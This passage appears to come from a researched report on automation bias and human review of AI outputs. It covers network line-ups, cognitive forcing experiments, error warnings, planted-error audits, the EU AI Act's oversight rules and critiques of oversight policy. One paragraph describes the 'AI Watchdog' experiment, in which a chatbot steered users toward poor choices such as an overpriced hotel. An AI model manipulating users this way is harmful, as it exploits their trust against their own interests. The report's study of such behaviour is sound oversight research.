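Line-ups work well for some statistical charts. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) reports that Majumder, Hofmann and Cook validated them for regression, which estimates how one quantity changes with another. When faulty data broke the assumptions of the conventional test, people looking at line-ups did much better than the test. *The Landscape of College-level Data Visualization Courses* (2024) describes using line-ups with maps, following Wickham and colleagues (2010). Teachers make the other maps in the line-up by shuffling the values among American states, and students are often surprised by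 how many clusters appear by chance.

The case for network line-ups is weaker because this evidence comes from charts and maps. In a related comparison, Allen and colleagues placed the jazz network beside a random network with the same number of musicians and links. Summary views of the two networks look clearly different, but the researchers did not hide which network was real. The random network also did not reflect that musicians play in bands, so the difference does not show that the jazz world had any structure beyond its bands.

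A network line-up would have practical limits too. Twenty graphs on one screen leave little room for each, and a viewer might fail to pick the real one because all 20 are too tangled to read. A wrong pick therefore does not prove that the groups are imaginary. The viewer also has to be new to the case, so the test suits an important claim better than 200 daily alerts. Finally, a graph can pass even if many of its links are false, because a bad merge can create an unusual pattern.

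*Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) compares line-ups to hypothesis tests and uncertainty displays to confidence intervals. An investigator may need both, because a line-up tests whether the groups could be due to chance, while an uncertainty display shows which links may be wrong.

### Trust junk and evil knobs

Adding information can make a display more convincing without making it easier to check. Wall and colleagues call a visualization "trust junk" if it increases trust but has no meaningful connection to the underlying model or data. They reviewed 65 papers and identified nine features that researchers credit with raising trust, including transparency, interactivity, uncertainty, provenance and extra views of the data. Several of these features are also remedies for over-reliance, so those remedies can make a system more persuasive too.

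Wall and colleagues compare these features to knobs that a designer can turn up. A few well-chosen views may help a reviewer understand a result, but too many can overwhelm her, and she may then rely on one simple cue, such as a star rating. An "evil knob" is a feature that can mislead or manipulate people, whether by design or through carelessness. For example, a control that changes only the colours of a graph could make a reviewer feel she had tested the model.

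The framework is a useful warning, but Wall and colleagues say it still needs validation. The best test so far is the bar exam experiment by Correll and colleagues, in which extra panels increased over-reliance on a discriminatory model. All the panels were accurate, so checking that each statement on a dashboard is true would not have caught the problem.

One way to judge an addition to a graph or dashboard is to ask whether it would look different if the result were wrong. A "built from 12 databases" badge would look the same above a true link and a false one, whereas the label "based on one report from 2009" gives the reviewer a reason to doubt that particular link.

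### Designing for scepticism

*Healthy skepticism in AI* (Marai, Baaden and colleagues, 2026) says that research on visual explanations of AI has mostly tried to increase trust. This made sense when researchers expected people to resist AI, but many users now trust it too readily. Marai and colleagues argue that visualization research should support both trust and healthy scepticism, so that people neither reject useful models nor accept their mistakes.

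They base this partly on their own work in medicine. In 2025, one group saw clinicians unconditionally trust a "digital twin", a model that predicts how a patient will respond to treatment, even though the researchers knew that some of its predictions were wrong. Another group saw physicians trust a tool for outlining the colon on scans, probably without knowing its limits. The article does not report how many clinicians behaved this way or what they decided, so these anecdotes cannot show how common over-reliance is.

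The digital twin came with a gallery of similar patients, which showed how the model worked. The people who helped build the model liked the gallery, but other users did not use it or see its value. Marai and colleagues conclude that an interactive explanation will not help someone who already trusts the system and does not want to explore it.

Their agenda therefore calls for warnings that appear without a click. It proposes displays that show:

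- gaps and imbalances in the data behind a model
- examples of its past failures
- its uncertainty and other current limits
- any decline in its accuracy over time

These displays also have to be unobtrusive, since people want to use the model and may resent constant warnings. Marai and colleagues present these designs as research directions, without claiming to know which ones work.

Marai and colleagues give an example from the digital twin, in which a yellow thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon shows how much data supported the model's recommendation. A decoy, which is a second prediction based on the most similar patients, appears beside the model's prediction and is meant to make the clinician pause and think. The designers had also considered plain text warnings, which Marai and colleagues compare to ineffective legal disclaimers, and more prominent markers, which hid the prediction.

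On an investigation graph, a similar icon could mark any cluster that depends on a single record, so the reviewer could see this without first suspecting the cluster. But the article gives no evidence that the icon or the decoy improves decisions, and either could make them worse. A clinician might read a thumbs-up as approval of the treatment, when it only means that the model had plenty of data. If the decoy agrees with the main prediction, she may become more confident, even though the same faults in the patient records could affect both predictions.

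## Changing how reviewers decide and who answers for the decision

An organisation can change how people review a graph or dashboard without changing the display itself. It can make reviewers form their own view before they see it, warn them about errors, or test them with planted mistakes. Laws and oversight bodies can also specify who must check the output and who is responsible for the result.

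### Deciding before seeing the output

Cognitive forcing interrupts a quick judgement and makes a person think before continuing. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether it also reduces over-reliance on AI.

In one study, 199 online workers saw pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested answers, but it picked the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals.

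Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. With cognitive forcing, participants had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. Others worked without AI.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient picked, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient picked when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
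| AI's wrong ingredient accepted | not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on the AI's choice of ingredient from 64% to 48%, but on meals where the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. When the choice of replacement was also counted, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly.

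Forcing also failed to improve accuracy across all the meals. The AI was right for 75% of them, so:

overall accuracy = 0.75 × accuracy when the AI is right + 0.25 × accuracy when it is wrong

When the AI was right, the formula and the table's figures give an accuracy of about 72% for people who saw its suggestion immediately and about 67% for people under forcing. With forcing, people seem to have rejected more good advice as well as more bad advice, and Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the result the same way. Forcing is therefore most useful where accepting a wrong output does more harm than rejecting a correct one.

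Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The direct comparison supports this only partly. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64), but the differences in trust and in willingness to use the system frequently could be due to chance. The rest of the claim depends on correlations, such as the finding that people who trusted a system more did worse when it was wrong.

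### Weaker results in 2026

Recent experiments give less support to cognitive forcing. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

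Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions exercise reduced over-reliance most effectively. The group that did this exercise had the lowest rate of over-reliance, but it differed significantly only from the what-if group, which had the highest. No group differed significantly from the people who did neither exercise.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, appears to contradict the first. It reverses the order of all four groups, ranking the assumptions group lowest for accuracy instead of highest. It also reverses the effect of the planted errors, so the researchers may have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. If they did, the adjusted analysis would favour the assumptions exercise over no exercise, but the paper as printed does not give enough information to tell.

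*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot tried to steer 150 people towards poor choices, such as an overpriced hotel. People without help followed 71.7% of these recommendations. A warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. Making people write a response as well had no detectable further benefit, but with only 30 people in each group, a small benefit could easily have gone undetected.

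The review *Who Does What* cites work suggesting that forcing may sometimes make automation bias worse.

None of these experiments used a network graph. An investigator cannot read every record before the software draws the graph, but she could read the two or three files behind a suspect's node and write down her view before the software shows the node's colour. The child-welfare teams in Douglas County similarly discussed each report before looking at the score.

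### Warnings about errors and reminders of responsibility

A warning takes less of the reviewer's time than a forced pause. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested warnings on people who used an AI dashboard to select job applicants. One group received general information about the system, another learned that it could make errors, and a third learned that they were responsible for the decision. Within each group, some people saw highly aggregated data and others less aggregated data.

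The warning about errors made people check more and rate their own decisions more highly. The reminder of responsibility did neither, which surprised the researchers. In the 1999 flight simulator experiment, students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility followed more wrong instructions. A reminder may not change that feeling, or people may accept that they are responsible but still not know what to check.

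People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants. This is a correlation, so careful people may have done both. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites the experiment among research that has not clearly shown that warnings protect decisions from wrong advice.

People shown highly aggregated data spent less time on that part of the dashboard. Kupfer and colleagues therefore recommend showing data that is less aggregated. But a summary takes less time to read than the details behind it, so these people may have been just as careful.

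Vicente and Matute measured over-reliance more directly. In their first experiment, 175 students classified 60 pictures of tissue as diseased or healthy, depending on whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI labelled each picture, but mislabelled all 10 pictures of one type. Students accepted 29% of the wrong labels when they knew nothing about the AI's accuracy, 20% when the instructions described it as 80% correct, and 13% when they described it as 20% wrong.

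The difference between the two wordings could be due to chance. The clear difference was between students who read "20% wrong" and students who had no information, and it appeared only in the second half of the task. The warning did not make students reject more of the correct labels.

Knowing how often the AI failed was not enough to keep students from following its wrong labels. Students given no information followed more wrong labels than either of the other groups, even though they later gave the most accurate estimate of the AI's error rate (22%, against a true rate of 17%). The warning may have worked by making students watch for errors from the start.

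In a second experiment, a general warning about AI errors and biases also helped. But in a third, people who received a warning and AI advice still made more errors than people who worked alone. That task was easy to do without help, which is rarely true of an investigation with thousands of records. An investigator may also see the same warning every day for years and stop noticing it.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

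An organisation can measure over-reliance in daily work by mixing cases with known errors into the real ones. Airport security does something similar, using software to insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. *The extended hollowed mind* proposes that researchers measure how often people correct planted AI errors and how long they spend checking. The experiments on cognitive forcing show that planted errors can measure over-reliance, but not that regular tests would reduce it at work.

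Planted errors are better for judging a team or a display than for judging one person. Suppose the insurer plants 20 wrong matches in a reviewer's files over a year and she accepts four. Her measured over-reliance is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 8% to 42%, so the insurer could not fairly rank her against a colleague. If ten reviewers together accept 40 of 200 planted errors, the interval narrows to about 15% to 26%, assuming they are all about equally careful.

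Planted errors may also make checking seem more worthwhile. If four of 200 alerts are wrong, only 2% of a reviewer's checks will find an error. Adding ten planted errors raises this to almost 7%, and she knows her employer will notice if she misses a planted one.

The planted errors have to resemble real ones. A misspelled name is easy to plant and catch, but a reviewer who spots it might still miss that two men called David Brown have been treated as one person. The insurer must also remove the fictional cases before anyone freezes an account or contacts the police.

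### Second reviewers and records of overrides

Adding a second reviewer is a common safeguard, but two people can make the same mistake. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation did not report and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss unreported events.

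A second reviewer is more useful if she works from different evidence and does not know what the first one decided. It also matters which decisions require a second review. In Allegheny County, hotline staff needed a supervisor's approval to close a case with a mandatory label, but not to follow the label. A rule like this protects children when the label is right, but it also makes accepting a wrong label easier than rejecting it.

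Logs of overrides can create the same imbalance. If the insurer's reviewers have to write a reason every time they reject a flag but can accept one with a single click, they have an incentive to accept. Requiring a short reason for both decisions would remove that incentive but add work.

The number of overrides alone does not show whether reviewers are doing well. Suppose ten of 100 flags are wrong and a reviewer rejects ten. The log would show the same total whether she rejected the ten wrong flags or ten correct ones. Later investigations may reveal which of the accepted flags were wrong, but usually nobody investigates the rejected ones. Planted errors avoid this problem because the organisation already knows the right answer.

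### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act names automation bias in Article 14, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include certain systems for policing, border control, hiring and access to public benefits. The article's main duties fall on providers, the organisations that develop a system or put it on the market under their own name. They must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

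- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 also requires two people to verify a match separately before a deployer acts on remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. EU or national law can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities where this rule would be disproportionate.

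The duty on automation bias concerns reviewers' awareness of the bias, so a provider does not have to show that reviewers reject any particular share of wrong outputs. Vicente and Matute point out that current laws do not define adequate supervision or the skills it requires. Their experiments suggest that a warning alone would be a weak safeguard, even if a regulator accepted it.

Amendments in July also gave providers and deployers more time to comply with the high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as policing and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

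Article 14 may not apply to many of the displays that investigators use. The Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but its entry on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The article would therefore probably not apply to the insurer's graph of suspicious garage claims.

### Local scrutiny of network analysis

An ethics committee advises West Midlands Police in England on its data science projects, but the chief constable makes the final decisions. Dempsey's 2021 paper on network analysis, written for the committee, describes governance as a job for both the committee and the police's own data scientists, who must make the process transparent and provide guidelines for its use. He recommends that someone review the nature of every connection the software finds.

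He also raises questions that no algorithm can answer, such as how many steps a network should extend from a suspect and which shared details should count as links. The purpose matters too, because a weak link to a gang may be a poor reason to investigate a teenager but a good reason to offer help.

The choice of database can make people look suspicious. If a network includes only people with convictions for violence, the software can find links only among them, and Dempsey warns that existing offenders could be "trapped within a cycle of constant suspicion". A reviewer looking at one graph would struggle to notice this, because the graph doesn't show anyone outside the database. A committee that examines the whole project is better placed to ask about the people left out.

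But a committee does not watch officers make individual decisions, so it can insist that the software mark inexact matches without knowing whether anyone reads the marks. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) addresses this problem in American anti-fraud work. Ugale, who directs the Program Integrity Alliance, a non-profit concerned with public spending, argues that pilots, audits and governance should examine how people use AI tools as well as whether the model is accurate. His examples of human bias include relying too much on a risk score and favouring familiar patterns of fraud.

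An agency could apply this idea in a pilot by planting errors, then giving some examiners the new display and others a plain list. Before giving its advice, an ethics committee could ask what share of the wrong flags each group accepted.

### The case against relying on human review

The legal scholar Ben Green makes a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 such policies and argues that people cannot provide the oversight that most of these policies expect. The policies then give a false sense of security, because a government can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who reviews it. That person may also take the blame for mistakes she had little chance of catching.

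In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, which supports his doubts about reviewers' abilities. *Augmentation or erosion* explains that the radiologists first saw ten mammograms with correct suggestions, which made the system seem credible. The system then gave wrong suggestions for 12 of the next 40. It was simulated and wrong unusually often, but real systems can also gain people's trust through a run of correct answers before they fail.

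Human review is most likely to catch a mistake when the reviewer has separate information, enough time and the authority to say no. Hotline staff in Allegheny County had other information about each family and overrode many of the wrong labels. The reviewers of the Minab school strike, however, reportedly depended on the same faulty record as the display.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and he wants the public to have a say before adoption. He does not propose removing the reviewers, but he wants agencies to provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. For a network graph, this would mean testing reviewers with planted errors before the police or a benefits office began using the graph.

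Amnesty International goes further and calls for a ban on AI risk-profiling systems. It considers them discriminatory and says they may give misleading results that violate international human rights law, according to Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026).

The EU already has a narrower ban in Article 5 of the AI Act, which forbids systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. It allows systems that support a human assessment if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. But if an officer accepts every score without checking the facts, a permitted system could work much like a forbidden one.

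One argument against a wider ban is that officials would still have to decide whom to investigate, often from the same faulty records and with biases of their own. Help from a fallible AI can improve decisions overall, as it did in the experiment with meals. A scoring system also leaves data that outsiders can examine, which is how researchers and journalists discovered the unequal treatment of pupils in Wisconsin.

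A biased model can affect everyone in a database, while a biased official affects only the cases that reach her desk. Greater accuracy would also not resolve every objection based on rights. Even if a graph correctly shows that a man's cousin is a fraudster, it can still be unfair to investigate the man for that reason alone.
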